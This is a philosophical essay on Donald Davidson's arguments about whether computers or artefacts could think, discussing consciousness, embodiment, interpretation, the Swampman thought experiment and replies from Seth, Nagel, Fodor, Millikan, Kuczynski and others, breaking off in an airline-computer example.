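Neither of Davidson's lists includes consciousness, in the sense of having any experience at all. He doesn't ask whether a person could lose it and still think, or whether a computer would have to gain it. Everyday cases don't settle whether thought requires consciousness. A woman in dreamless sleep still believes that her sister lives in Leeds, so a person can have a belief while conscious of nothing. But she will wake up, and we can't infer from her case whether a creature that had never been conscious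 could believe anything.

Davidson's argument that material doesn't matter is strongest for belief, because a belief could keep its relations to other beliefs and to the world in a different material. For example, the woman's belief about her sister commits her to believing that her sister lives in England, and it shows in where she sends the birthday card.

A toothache has no such relations. It can't contradict anything, nothing follows from it, and no belief or desire would be irrational to combine with it. The principle of charity therefore doesn't apply to it. We can interpret a man's wish that the pain would stop, and his belief that a dentist could help, but it seems possible to specify all of that and still wonder whether anything hurts. Davidson's argument about belief therefore doesn't yet give us a reason to accept the same conclusion about pain.

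Emotions fall in between. A skater's fear that the ice will break has a proposition as its object, and an interpreter can identify the fear from her beliefs about the ice and from her keeping to the edge of the pond. Davidson has cases like this in mind when he says that our fears and other feelings, however private, can be identified only by tying them to external objects and events. Identifying feelings this way leaves out the dread itself, if dread is more than a belief and a desire, and feelings that are not about anything.

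In a later essay, "What Thought Requires", Davidson denies that strict laws could connect thoughts with physical events, but remarks that psychologists have found plenty of laws connecting physical quantities with sensations. He expects no such laws for thoughts because we attribute thoughts by standards of rationality, which don't apply to sensations. So sensation may depend more closely on the workings of the body than belief does. But a law about how loud a sound seems doesn't show that only something made of flesh can hear.

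Block adds a reason to distrust the outward signs. When his hollow-headed body winces, the best explanation is that somebody designed it to copy our winces, and we don't need to suppose that it is in pain. Nobody designed us to copy anything, so our own winces need another explanation. If this is right, origin matters after all, though only as evidence. An object built to imitate us might still feel pain, but its cries would be weaker evidence of pain than a cat's.

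The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that material matters to consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he defends the view that only living systems can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He uses Thomas Nagel's definition, on which a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, and contrasts this with intelligence, which is about what a system can do. He doesn't rule out conscious artefacts or claim that life has to be based on carbon, but he thinks a conscious artefact would have to be much closer to a living thing than a conventional digital computer is.

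In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, an essay for general readers, Seth argues partly against the idea that another material could do exactly what a brain does. We can separate a computer's program from the machine and run it on a different one, but he argues that brains probably allow no such separation. A nerve cell keeps itself alive as well as passing on signals, and the two activities overlap. He cites the neuroscientists Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who found that some neurons fire apparently to clear the waste products of their own metabolism. A perfect silicon replacement for such a cell would also need a metabolism, which Seth thinks silicon is unsuited to provide.

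Seth objects to a popular thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that do the same job. The usual conclusion is that the person would stay conscious throughout, so consciousness doesn't depend on the material. Seth replies that the replacement can't start, because no silicon part would do quite the same job as a neuron.

Davidson could accept all of this, since he claims only an indifference in principle. He also has less need of perfect replacements than someone defending the thought experiment. If a silicon neuron left out the spikes that clear waste, its owner might still talk, plan and remember well enough for us to interpret her, which on Davidson's account would be enough for belief. Seth's point has more force for consciousness, because nobody knows how exact the replacement would have to be. But he still has to show that consciousness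 requires what silicon leaves out.

In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner says that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. If a lifeless machine could have the same properties, they can't explain why only living things are conscious, and the theory would be about those properties, whether or not the thing that had them was alive.

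Seth's contrast between intelligence and consciousness leaves open where thought in Davidson's sense belongs. Seth counts an ant that learns its way home across a desert as arguably intelligent. Davidson would not say that the ant has beliefs, so he requires more of a thinker than Seth requires of an intelligent system. Davidson's lists do not cover whether thought also requires consciousness. If it does, and consciousness requires life, as Seth suggests, then a lifeless computer could have no beliefs, however well we could interpret it. If thought does not require consciousness, an artefact could have many beliefs without feeling anything.

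Searle would reject Davidson's division of the question. He says that pain and love are neither harder nor easier for a computer than cognition, because a program only simulates each of them, and a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. Davidson can answer that believing is less like being wet than like playing chess, where the pieces can be ivory or plastic as long as the right relations hold between them. This is a good answer for belief, but it doesn't help with pain, which does seem more like getting wet.

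### How much body a thinker needs

Davidson thinks we can disregard an object's size and shape only if it can still communicate enough of its feelings and intentions, as well as its beliefs. He says our first reaction will probably be that appearance can't matter to intelligence, and that we may even feel our moral perception is at stake. We have learned not to judge people's minds by their looks, and it seems wrong to judge a robot's that way.

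According to Davidson's "Turing's Test", an interpreter who wants to know what an object means by its words has to see how they depend on things that both of them can observe. The object must therefore be able to respond to many of the things the interpreter notices, and the interpreter must be able to tell that it is responding to them. Suppose a creature could detect only magnetic fields, and we had no instruments to detect them. It might make different sounds as the fields changed, but we couldn't connect the sounds to anything, so we couldn't begin to work out what it was talking about.

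Davidson lists differences that would limit both communication and thought if they were large enough. They include differences in what a creature can perceive, in its size and mobility, and in its ability to show thoughts and emotions through movement and expression. He says the details of the sense organs don't matter, since blind people can perceive the same things as sighted people, and that there are many ways to express an emotion. For example, a robot that drooped its antennae when its plans failed might be as easy to read as a man who frowned.

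Turing said there would be little point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it in artificial flesh. Davidson replies that Turing may be right about the skin, but that the question is more open than Turing thought. Turing hoped to draw a fairly sharp line between our physical and intellectual capacities, and Davidson denies that there is one.

The body puts the object in touch with the things it thinks about, and it lets other people see what the object is thinking. Failing to do the first is plainly more serious. If nothing outside an object has ever affected it in a way that it could learn from, Davidson's externalism gives us reason to say that it has no thoughts about the world. If outside things have affected it in that way but it can't show us what it thinks, it is less obvious why we should doubt that it thinks.

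Suppose a woman becomes completely paralysed after forty years of ordinary life. She hears and understands her family talking at the bedside, but she can't speak or blink, and no one can tell what she is thinking. Surely she is still thinking, and Davidson can agree, because he says only that what we *could* not interpret is not thought. We could have interpreted her before the paralysis, and might do so again if she recovered or if somebody invented a device that turned her brain activity into speech.

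But once we count what a device would let us do, fewer differences in size and shape will rule out thought. Block imagines a race of beings so slow that they look almost inanimate to us. Time-lapse films show them holding conversations, in which they remark that they can make sense of us only by watching slowed-down films of us. These beings would be thinking whether or not anybody had invented the camera. If "could" covers only what we can do unaided, we have to deny thought to them and perhaps to the woman in the bed. A strange body will rarely count against thought, however, if "could" covers any instrument someone might one day build.

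Davidson does not say which reading he means. The generous one is more believable, and it still requires a body for its first job, perceiving things to think about. A device that reads brain activity would help the paralysed woman because she already has thoughts about her family to convey. The same device would not be enough for a sealed box that had never perceived anything, because the box would have nothing to talk about.

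### Thoughts beyond our reach

Even on the generous reading, Davidson uses human beings as the standard for what counts as a thought, which invites the charge of parochialism. Block calls a theory of mind chauvinist if it denies mental properties to things that have them, and Davidson's theory looks chauvinist about any mind too strange for us to understand.

Nagel makes the case for such minds in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), arguing directly against Davidson. He asks us to imagine people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They can talk and reason about many things, but they will never understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. If they were the only people who had ever existed, there would still be truths about the world that they could not grasp. If one of them claimed that whatever they could not conceive made no sense, he would be wrong. Nagel thinks we may be in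 the same position, and that there could be beings whose understanding exceeds ours as ours exceeds that of the permanent nine-year-olds.

Davidson had given his main reply in advance, in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974). There he argues against the idea that different peoples might organise the world with concepts so unlike each other that neither could translate what the other said. Such peoples would each have a language, and many of its sentences would be true. But we understand the claim that a sentence in another language is true through examples such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". Here we translate the foreign sentence, because we state in our own language what has to be the case for it to be true. So Davidson thinks we have no clear idea of what is being described when someone calls a language largely true but impossible to translate.

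In the same essay, Davidson considers whether we might reach untranslatable thoughts in steps. Perhaps we could translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians could translate Plutonian, though we couldn't translate Plutonian ourselves. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. They might seem to tell us so, but if what they did made no sense to us as translation, we would have reason to wonder whether we had understood their word for "translate".

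This shows that we would have trouble recognising Plutonian as a language, but Nagel never claimed that we could recognise such things. His nine-year-olds cannot recognise a proof of Gödel's theorem either. The argument about truth is more fundamental, because it concerns what we can mean as well as what we can find out. But even if we need translation to explain what makes a particular foreign sentence true, it doesn't follow that a sentence has to be translatable by us to be true. I can't say what is written in a sealed letter, but I understand the suggestion that some of it is true. Davidson could answer that I know the letter is in a language somebody reads, and that he is asking what makes the marks a language at all.

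Nagel's example also helps Davidson. The nine-year-olds could not follow a physicist's lecture, but they could see her look for her glasses, complain about the coffee and run for a train. They could easily tell that she had thoughts, though some of her thoughts were beyond them. Davidson could accept beings superior to us in this way if he required only that we be able to interpret a good part of what each thinker thinks. His remark that we must find a creature "largely rational" fits this weaker requirement, but his flat statement that what we could not interpret is not thought conflicts with it, because that statement rules out even the few thoughts we could not understand.

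The weaker requirement is much easier to believe. Under it, a computer that proved theorems no human could follow might count as thinking about them if we could make sense of much else that it said and did. If we could make sense of nothing it said or did, Davidson would say we had no reason to call its output theorems.

In "What Thought Requires", Davidson admits that much of what he has said about the complexity of thought may seem appropriate only to human thought, and may reveal a provincial attitude. He answers, "Well, perhaps," but says the important question is whether a creature has concepts at all, however simple, and that nothing has concepts unless it can understand that it might be mistaken. This condition applies to any thinker, and on the face of it doesn't mention human beings.

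Davidson then argues that a creature can get the idea of a mistake only with the help of a second creature, and that the two must be "very much alike" in what they notice and group together. But they need only resemble each other, so two Martians could meet this condition even if they were nothing like us. If he had stopped there, he could have held that every thought must be open to some interpreter without requiring the interpreter to be human.

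Davidson also asks what makes a creature's responses to several lions similar to one another, and answers that our concepts do. On his view, nobody can say from a neutral standpoint that the two Martians are reacting in the same way to the same thing, because anyone who says it must use their own concepts, and ours are human. But we use human concepts in everything we say, including what we say about rocks, and we don't conclude that the only rocks are those we could describe. Davidson still needs a reason why thoughts should be different. He would appeal to his claim that we identify thoughts by norms of rationality, which we never have to apply to rocks, but he would need to show that those norms bind every possible thinker and not just every interpreter like us.

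Nagel, who says there might be minds that no human being could interpret even in part, also needs to explain what would make their inner states thoughts. A thunderstorm too is complicated and responds to its surroundings, and we often fail to predict it. We say it has no thoughts because we find no beliefs or desires that would make sense of what it does, and we would find none in a wholly alien mind either.

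## History, the feature that cannot be detached

Davidson writes under his fourth heading, "Thoughts require a history." He says a thinker must be able to learn and must already have learned a great deal. He also holds that a thought can be about squid only if it "somehow traces back causally to appropriate samples", and the same goes for thoughts about stars and sawdust.

The word "somehow" allows for indirect connections. A girl who has never seen the sea can wonder how many arms a squid has because she read about squid in a book. The book's author had learned about them from someone else, and so on back to people who had caught squid. Davidson also limits the claim to "ordinary thoughts about ordinary objects", so it doesn't obviously cover thoughts about prime numbers. He doesn't discuss unicorns, which don't exist, but he would presumably trace a thought about a unicorn back to horses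 and horns.

Davidson's main argument, in "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), is that without such causal connections nobody could learn a language or find out what other people think. This is a plausible account of how we acquire our words, but it doesn't show that a thing must learn a word in order to mean something by it. An interpreter also seems to need only the connections that hold while he is watching. Davidson therefore needs a further reason to think the past matters in itself.

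### Dogs and cogs

In "Turing's Test", Davidson imagines a woman who has never seen or heard of a dog, but who grew up among animals that seem in every way the same as dogs, which he calls cogs. When she meets her first dog she says "That's a dog", just as we would. Davidson thinks she is mistaken, because her word "dog" applies to cogs. She is now ready to use the word just as we are, so the difference in meaning must come from her past.

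Davidson credits this argument to the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, who published it in 1975 with a different example. Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in rivers and taps looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. Davidson calls this liquid twater. A woman on Earth and her physical double on Twin Earth each look at a glass and say, "Here's a glass of water." Both are right, because the first means water and the second means twater. If somebody secretly swapped them and they said it again, both would be wrong.

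Davidson accepts Putnam's conclusion but admits that this one example may not establish it. Somebody could insist that "water" applies to anything odourless that we can drink, swim in and sail on, or that the woman's "dog" applies to any animal of that general appearance. *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* describes a case where this kind of answer seems right. Suppose everything magenta on Earth gets its colour from one surface texture, and everything magenta on Twin Earth from another. A visitor from Earth who calls a Twin Earth curtain magenta is right, even though she has only met the Earth texture before. So how far the past settles what a word means depends partly on the kind of word it is.

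The cog case also supports at most part of what Davidson concludes about computers. Because of her past, the woman means something different by her word than we do, but she still means something. Davidson says that the computer that responds "That's a dog" can't mean dog by the word, and that there is no reason to think it means anything at all. The woman's case may support the first claim, but it doesn't support the second.

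Davidson admits it is unclear exactly what kind of history each kind of thinking requires, but he thinks some cases are clear enough. Someone born long after the American Civil War can't remember it, however much she has heard about it.

### Swampman

Davidson's best-known example of a missing history comes from "Knowing One's Own Mind". He imagines standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. His body breaks down into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into his exact physical replica, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, and appears to return their greetings in English. It moves into his house and seems to write articles on radical interpretation, and nobody notices a difference.

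Davidson insists that there is a difference between him and his replica, Swampman. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and he can't know their names or remember Davidson's house. Davidson also says that the sound "house" has no meaning when Swampman makes it, because Swampman didn't learn it in circumstances that would give it one. Davidson doesn't see how Swampman can mean anything by his sounds or "have any thoughts".

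It is easy to accept that Swampman can't recognise or remember anything, because we use those words only of someone with the right past, but much harder to accept that he has no thoughts. Davidson describes a man who is wrongly sure that he had a pint of ale at lunch. The man doesn't remember drinking it, but he does believe that he drank it. If Swampman were like him, he would have many false beliefs about his own past, and presumably some true ones about geography. To deny him even the false beliefs, Davidson has to show that without a history Swampman could have no thoughts about ale or lunch.

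Davidson introduced the Swampman example for a different purpose, to show that a thought can be a state of a person's body even though we identify it partly by things outside the body. He compared thoughts with sunburn. Two people may have skin in exactly the same condition, one from lying in the sun and the other from some other cause. Only the first is sunburned, yet sunburn is a condition of the skin. Similarly, Davidson and Swampman could have matching brains and different thoughts. The comparison shows that this position is coherent, but not that it is true. A critic could say that having a belief is less like being sunburned than like having red skin, which both people have whatever the cause.

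Davidson softens the verdict in a footnote to the 1987 essay, stressing that he isn't denying that an accidental or artificial object could think. Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire a causal history that would let us say he was speaking or thinking of things in the world.

Davidson returned to the example in "Representation and Interpretation" with some details changed. The lightning now strikes a rotten log, and he no longer mentions his own destruction, so he and the double could presumably meet. He still blames the double's missing history, but taken literally, he now denies it feelings as well as thoughts, which he didn't do in 1987. The claim about samples can't justify that, because a toothache isn't about anything and so doesn't need to trace back to anything. Davidson may have been thinking only of feelings that do have an object, such as being pleased to see a friend.

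### Origin and history

Davidson says Swampman's lack of thoughts is not due to his origin. But his origin can seem no different from his lack of history, because every new object starts out with no history. Anything we say about Swampman's past on his first morning seems to be about how he came into existence.

But Swampman can later acquire the history he lacks, even though his origin will stay the same. Suppose a country gives the vote to anyone who has lived there for five years. A woman who arrived yesterday by parachute can't vote, and neither can a man who arrived yesterday by ferry. In five years they both can, regardless of how they arrived. Davidson's requirement works in the same way. A newborn baby has an ordinary human origin but no thoughts about squid. Swampman's origin is extraordinary, but on Davidson's view he will be able to think about many things if he spends ten years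 among us.

Swampman's origin explains how he can talk without having a history. People normally spend years learning to hold a conversation, but the lightning gave him that ability at once. Davidson can accept this, because he claims only that the lack of a history, whatever its cause, prevents Swampman from thinking. A baby born able to talk in full sentences would have the same problem despite its ordinary origin.

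### The first thought

Davidson doesn't say how much time Swampman needs before he can have a thought, and it presumably varies from one thought to another. Although Swampman will never remember Davidson's childhood, he might be able to think about houses fairly soon, since he lives in one, and about squid only after he has seen one or heard about them from other people.

Even houses are a difficult case. A child becomes ready to use the word "house" by encountering houses, but Swampman was ready to use it before he had seen one. The first house he sees only triggers a response that the lightning had already given him, and may not change that response. If a creature's history has to explain how it came to use its words, merely seeing houses won't give Swampman the history he needs.

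Davidson could say that a history may also count if it maintains a response that already exists. People forget words they never use, and they adjust the ones they use when other people misunderstand them. After some years, Swampman would still call houses "houses" partly because of his experiences with them. If those experiences had been different, he would have dropped the word or changed how he used it. This would give him the kind of history Davidson asks for, though it might take much longer than a walk through town.

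Swampman also could not acquire his thoughts one at a time, since Davidson holds that any thought requires many others. His first thoughts would have to arrive together or emerge gradually. A growing child's thoughts emerge gradually too, but her abilities grow along with them. Swampman converses as well at the start as he does a year later, so an observer could not detect the change from his conduct.

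On Davidson's account, if Swampman hits someone on his first afternoon, he doesn't intend to, because intentions are thoughts and he doesn't yet think. *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* notes that it would be very difficult to maintain that we can't hold him responsible for this reason. On the same account, we could blame him if he did the same thing a few years later.

### Whether an exact copy thinks at once

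The verdict on Swampman is hard to reconcile with two other passages in "Representation and Interpretation". The first is the opening argument that an artefact could think, because people could in principle build an object "indistinguishable in every way from a natural person". If the likeness is only physical, the newly built object has no more history than Swampman and so, by the same verdict, has no thoughts.

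If an object like a natural person in "every way" must also share a person's past, nobody could build one, because that past includes being born. Davidson must therefore mean an object like a person in every way that matters to thought, including history but not origin. People could produce one by building something able to learn and letting it live in the world for twenty years. On this reading the argument works, but it relies on a distinction between origin and history that Davidson hasn't yet drawn.

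In the other passage, on page 90, Davidson says that the builder of a molecule-by-molecule copy might not know "what or how his creation thinks or feels". This wording suggests that the copy does think, but two pages earlier Davidson said that an object physically identical to himself would not think.

The most charitable reading is that Davidson has skipped the intervening years. He uses the copy to illustrate a claim about artificial objects that think and act enough like people, so he may be assuming it has already been in the world long enough to qualify. He wants to show that the concepts of chemistry are too unlike those of psychology for the builder to infer thoughts from molecules, and that point doesn't depend on when the thinking begins.

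This reading adds a second reason for the builder's ignorance. If thoughts depend partly on past dealings with the world, someone who has studied only the inside of the copy lacks some of the relevant information. Davidson would have to say that even a builder with a complete physical record of everything the copy had ever dealt with might not know what it thinks. He would probably readily accept this, given his view of the two sets of concepts.

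Another reading also reconciles the passages. The copy's word "dog" has a causal connection with dogs, because dogs affected the original person's brain and the builder reproduced that brain. Swampman has no such connection, since his resemblance to Davidson is a coincidence. If a thought only has to trace back "somehow" to samples, perhaps the copy inherits enough history to think at once. But then, of two physically identical and equally new objects, one could think and the other could not, solely because they came into existence differently.

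Davidson seems to rule this out when he says that an artefact must itself have learned from causal interactions with the world. The girl who reads about squid meets this condition, since reading is one of her own interactions with the world, but the copy has so far learned nothing. In "Turing's Test", Davidson is a little more cautious. He says somebody's knowledge of dogs probably played a role in the history of the computer that responds "That's a dog", but that this "may not justify" the idea that the computer knows anything about dogs.

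### Dispositions in place of history

The report that Swampman is easy to interpret caused another problem for Davidson. Lepore and Ludwig point out that the example is in tension with radical interpretation, which relies on how a speaker responds to things now. *Swampman, response-dependence, and meaning* (2012) argues that the conflict is worse than they realise, because the example involves two incompatible accounts of meaning. Both tie the meaning of a word to how a suitable person responds to it under suitable conditions, but they differ on whether the responses only have to be possible or must actually have occurred.

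Davidson partly answers this in "Turing's Test", where he says that we can understand an artefact's mind, if it has one, but only if we watch for long enough to observe some of its history. By the time anyone has finished interpreting Swampman, he will have a history too. Interpretation and the history requirement therefore need conflict only over what he thought and meant at the beginning.

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor believed that Swampman had thoughts from the beginning. *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* quotes a 1994 passage in which he says that Swampman can think that it is Wednesday, or that water is wet. Water has never caused Swampman to say "water", but it would do so in circumstances close to his actual ones, and for Fodor "it's the counterfactuals that count for content". This view requires him to give up Putnam's verdict that a woman from Earth and her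 double on Twin Earth mean different things by "water". The two would react in the same way to whatever was in a glass, so if meaning depends only on their dispositions, they mean the same thing.

*Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* proposes that we can keep both intuitions. Interpreters consider both how a speaker has used a word and how she is disposed to use it, and they usually give past use more weight. This explains why the two women mean different things. But Swampman has no past use to outweigh his dispositions, so his dispositions can settle what he means. Similarly, a will can override the claims of the next of kin, but if there is no will, the next of kin inherit the estate. On this view, Davidson was wrong to infer from the importance of history that a speaker without one means nothing.

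The paper also uses Davidson's own method against him. A radical interpreter decides what a remark means partly from how the speaker later uses the same words. If Swampman goes on to use "water" for water, the interpreter can reasonably give the word that meaning in his first sentence too.

I find this the most persuasive reply to Davidson's sweeping verdict of 1987, because it appeals to the practice from which he derives the importance of history. But it runs into difficulty if a second bolt of lightning destroys Swampman after one minute. There is then no later use of his words to read back into his earlier ones, so we have to consider what he would have gone on to say, which means relying on dispositions alone, as Fodor does.

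Millikan (2014; first published in *Mind & Language*, 1996) argues in *On Swampkinds* that dispositions alone can't determine what Swampman is thinking about. Swampman would react to Davidson's wife as his own wife. But he might also mistake her sister Elise for her in the garden, and he would fail to recognise the wife if she were disguised well enough. He would call a mechanical rabbit a rabbit if he met one on a testing ground at Disneyland. To conclude that he is thinking of the wife, or of real rabbits, we have to set aside some of these circumstances as abnormal, and Millikan asks what would entitle us to do so.

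Millikan thinks that, for an ordinary person, the past has to determine which circumstances are normal for using a skill. She can tell a beech from an elm at some distance in reasonable light because she acquired the skill in conditions like those. Swampman didn't acquire his skills under any conditions, so no set of circumstances is normal for him. Fodor would say that only nearby possibilities count, but he then has to explain what makes a possibility nearby. Millikan admits that demanding an explanation from the other side is not the best way to argue, but her examples show that the appeal to dispositions is much less simple than it sounds.

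Davidson faces a similar problem about history. The child's past encounters with dogs also involved light reaching her eyes and patterns forming on her retinas, so something has to make her word about dogs rather than the light or the patterns. He appeals to the reactions of a second creature to settle this. If Millikan is right, we need history to fix what a thought is about, but history may not be enough by itself.

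### Whether thinking as such needs causal ties

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts that certain thoughts require causal ties but denies that thinking in general does. He imagines Robo-John, a machine that behaves exactly like an ordinary man named John. To rule out the possibility that its builders passed on their knowledge of Plato and water, he supposes that a sandstorm put it together. Kuczynski agrees with Davidson that Robo-John can't be referring to Plato when he says "Plato was wise", but he doesn't think it follows that Robo-John can't think.

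Kuczynski compares Robo-John with a brain kept alive in a vat. The brain can't think about Socrates, but it can still dream. When we dream of unicorns and goblins, our images aren't of anything real, yet we are plainly thinking. He suggests that such a brain could grasp propositions that say only that something of a certain kind exists. One could think that a creature with pointed ears is chasing a creature with floppy ears without any connection to either of them, whereas thinking that a particular cat, Toonces, is chasing a particular dog, Fido, requires some connection to the two animals.

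Davidson's claim covers kinds of thing as well as individuals. Squid and sawdust are kinds, and so are ears, so we would still need samples after removing the names of the animals. Kuczynski anticipates this reply and says that to have the concept of a leg we only need to know what legs do, which we could know without a connection to an actual leg. But legs carry bodies across the ground, and the same question arises about bodies and ground. The example of dreams doesn't settle the question either, because people who dream of goblins have seen faces.

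Kuczynski has a stronger case with mathematics. He thinks it would be nonsense to say that you were a better mathematician than an exact twin of your brain just because you had dealt with your surroundings and it had not. Davidson's remarks about samples don't explain why a creature without a history couldn't think about prime numbers. Davidson would have to argue that mathematical thought depends on other thoughts, and that some of these are about ordinary things.

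Kuczynski also considers the objection that no creature could grasp any proposition without causal ties to the world. He answers that we should then stop defining intelligence as an ability to see how propositions bear on one another, because an exact twin of Einstein's brain would obviously not be stupid, even if many of its apparent thoughts had nothing to be about. Davidson could agree that the twin is not stupid, since it might learn physics from a few weeks of conversation. But it could be that quick to acquire thoughts without having any yet.

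Part of the disagreement comes from how Kuczynski reads "Turing's Test". He takes Davidson to be arguing that Turing's machine can't think because it lacks the right causal ties, but Davidson's main complaint there is that typed answers don't give the interrogator enough evidence to decide whether the machine means anything. Kuczynski's objection is stronger against the claim that Swampman has no thoughts at all than against the narrower claim about stars and squid.

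### Evolutionary history

Karen Neander and David Papineau also published papers on Swampman in the 1996 issue of *Mind & Language* that included Millikan's, and Louise Antony and Dennett wrote about him that year too. Much of this debate concerned theories that Davidson didn't hold. According to biological theories of content, what a state represents depends on the functions natural selection gave the creature's brain. A frog's brain, for example, might have the function of detecting flies because detecting flies helped earlier frogs survive. Swampman has no ancestors, so on these theories nothing in his head has any such function.

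Millikan says that Davidson was concerned with Swampman's missing personal past, whereas she was mainly concerned with his missing evolutionary past. She had imagined her own example of an accidental double in 1984. She argues that if Swampman's brain happened to make good soup for cannibals, making soup would be as much its function as thinking. Nothing specifies whether he is using his brain correctly. She concludes that he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and so doesn't think at all.

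After ten years, Davidson would allow that Swampman had thoughts, but according to *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice*, Millikan and Neander are willing to deny it even then. A human baby has the evolutionary history they require, but has hardly begun to acquire the history Davidson requires.

Neander and Papineau defended biological theories against the intuition that Swampman obviously thinks. Millikan reports Neander's argument that philosophers should not interfere with biologists' definition of a species, which excludes Swampman from *Homo sapiens*. Papineau compared the biological theory with the discovery that water is H2O. We don't reject the chemistry just because we feel inclined to call the liquid on Twin Earth "water", and he thinks we shouldn't reject a good theory of representation just because we feel inclined to say that Swampman has beliefs. Fred Dretske similarly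 imagined a whirlwind assembling an exact copy of his Toyota. We would probably call one of the dials its fuel gauge, though nobody had put it there to measure fuel.

None of this shows whether a creature must have a history of learning in order to think. A Davidsonian doesn't need to say anything about the function of Swampman's heart or which species he belongs to. The intuition that Swampman thinks as soon as he leaves the swamp is a problem for both kinds of theory, but Papineau's reply would help Davidson only if Davidson treated his own requirement as an empirical discovery, whereas he presents it as part of what it is to have a thought.

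### Far-fetched cases as evidence

In *Get Real*, his reply to fourteen essays about his work, Dennett (1994) refuses to draw lessons from such cases. He says that some philosophers, unlike him, think it important that Swampmen are logically possible, even if the laws of nature rule them out. A theory of belief would need to cover every logically possible creature only if we were looking for the essence of belief, and he doesn't think belief has an essence of that sort.

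Davidson can't dismiss the case merely because it is unlikely. He says that a creature *cannot* have a thought about squid without the right kind of causal history, which appears to be a claim about every possible thinker. If any possible creature, however unlikely, could have that thought without that history, the claim would be false.

We have other reasons to distrust our reactions. *Swampman*, a post on a philosophy blog, reports Bill Lycan's proposal that nobody should mention Swampman again, because some people find it obvious that he has thoughts and others that he doesn't. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* points out how much luck the story involves. Swampman's senses happen to suit the way light travels through the local air, his lungs suit its gases, and he talks like the people he meets. The paper suggests that this improbability partly explains some of the intuitions about him.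 We never meet anyone who can talk without having learned to, so it is hard to imagine the ability clearly without the learning.

*Why Swampman would not even get as far as thinking it was* argues that the experiment fails on its own terms, because Swampman comes into existence suddenly and in a different place from Davidson. Davidson says that the replica moves exactly as he did, which can't be literally true if it starts where the tree stood. But he could say instead that it moves as he would have moved from there, and the question about its thoughts would remain.

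Millikan suggests that the dispute may be merely verbal. She recalls William James's story of campers who walked round a tree while a squirrel kept to the far side of the trunk, always facing them. They disagreed over whether they had gone round the squirrel. They had been to the north, east, south and west of it but never behind it, and usually the two go together. Similarly, a man's thoughts about his wife involve an evolutionary past, a personal past, a certain arrangement in his brain and a readiness to respond to her. When one of these is missing, we may only be deciding how to use the word "thought".

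Millikan thinks the question of whether Swampman has thoughts on his first day is more than verbal. She argues that we can learn about one human being by studying others because they belong to a species with a shared history, and that we have no such grounds for conclusions about Swampman. That supports her evolutionary requirement, but Davidson would need a different reason. He treated the question of whether to call an artefact a person as verbal, so a critic could fairly ask why the question about Swampman is any more substantial.

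Davidson wrote in 1987 that "no science fiction or thought experiments are required" to make his case for the causal foundation of thought. If so, we can give up Swampman and still accept that human thought depends on a history, because the argument from learning and interpretation is about creatures that do learn. It is much less clear that this argument applies to a creature that never needed to learn.

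## The supporting repertoire that one thought requires

Davidson thinks talk of computers playing chess is metaphorical, although he admits in "Representation and Interpretation" that he talks this way himself. A machine may be good at chess, making change or proving theorems, but he says being good at one task isn't enough. Playing chess, like any other activity that involves thought, needs a supporting repertoire.

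### What it takes to play chess

Davidson's argument takes up less than a page, and we can set it out in five steps:

1. To play chess, a player must want to win, or at least understand what winning is.
2. To understand what winning is, the player needs a general idea of winning that applies to other activities besides chess.
3. That general idea requires the concept of a rule or convention, the idea of doing something for its own sake, and the ability to classify some activities as games.
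4. A move in a game is intentional, so the player must make it for a reason, which consists of a desire for some outcome and a belief that the move may help to bring it about.
5. Nothing can have one desire without having many.

It follows that a device that only produced good moves would not be playing chess, however good the moves were.

The second half of step 1 allows for a father who lets his daughter win. He doesn't want to win, but he is still playing, and he couldn't lose on purpose without knowing what winning was.

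Step 2 is harder to accept, and Davidson gives no reason for it. A girl who has learned only one game surely knows what it is to win at it. In "What Thought Requires", however, he says that the point of a concept is that it applies to any item in an indefinitely large class. So if the girl could recognise only checkmate as winning, he could reply that she had the concept of checkmate but not of winning.

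To play chess, the girl needs some idea of a contest as well as a desire for checkmate, though chess may be the only contest she has come across. A woman composing a chess problem also wants to reach checkmate, but she moves the pieces of both colours and has no opponent to beat.

To support step 5, Davidson asks whether a chess computer meets the ordinary conditions for wanting something, though he grants that it may "in some sense" have the aim of winning. Our desires compete with other things we value, change with experience, and weaken if repeatedly frustrated. A woman who wants to win may still offer a draw because her last train is about to leave. If she loses every week for a year, she may take up bridge instead.

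This describes most desires well, but not all. A football supporter can spend forty years wanting his team to win the cup without tiring of the wish. Competition between desires seems more important, because we learn how much people want something from what they will give up for it. A chess program also gives things up, as when it sacrifices a knight to expose the enemy king, but it is only comparing ways to win, and it has nothing like the train to weigh against winning itself.

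Davidson hasn't ruled out a creature that cares about winning above everything else. But even such a fanatic would want to free her bishop and protect her queen, and would have beliefs about how to do both. She would need many desires and beliefs even if none of her desires competed with her desire to win.

We might credit the computer with a desire simply because this helps us predict its moves. Davidson answers a similar suggestion in "Rational Animals". Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might reasonably say that one of them wanted to destroy an aeroplane. Davidson thinks this person would be justified but wrong. The missile moves as it does because its builders had that desire. This explanation is better because it doesn't imply that the missile has the potential for the rich range of behaviour that a thinking creature must have. The builders' purposes alone can't settle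 the question, since Davidson holds that a manufactured object could think. The missile's narrow range of behaviour counts much more heavily against its having a desire.

### Information in the computer and information the computer has

Davidson makes a similar argument about belief with the example of an airline computer. A traveller consults it and learns when the flight to London leaves. Davidson asks whether the computer knows what she has learned. Nobody would ask this about a printed timetable, though she could have learned the same thing from one. We are more tempted to suppose that the computer knows the answer because it responds to her question.

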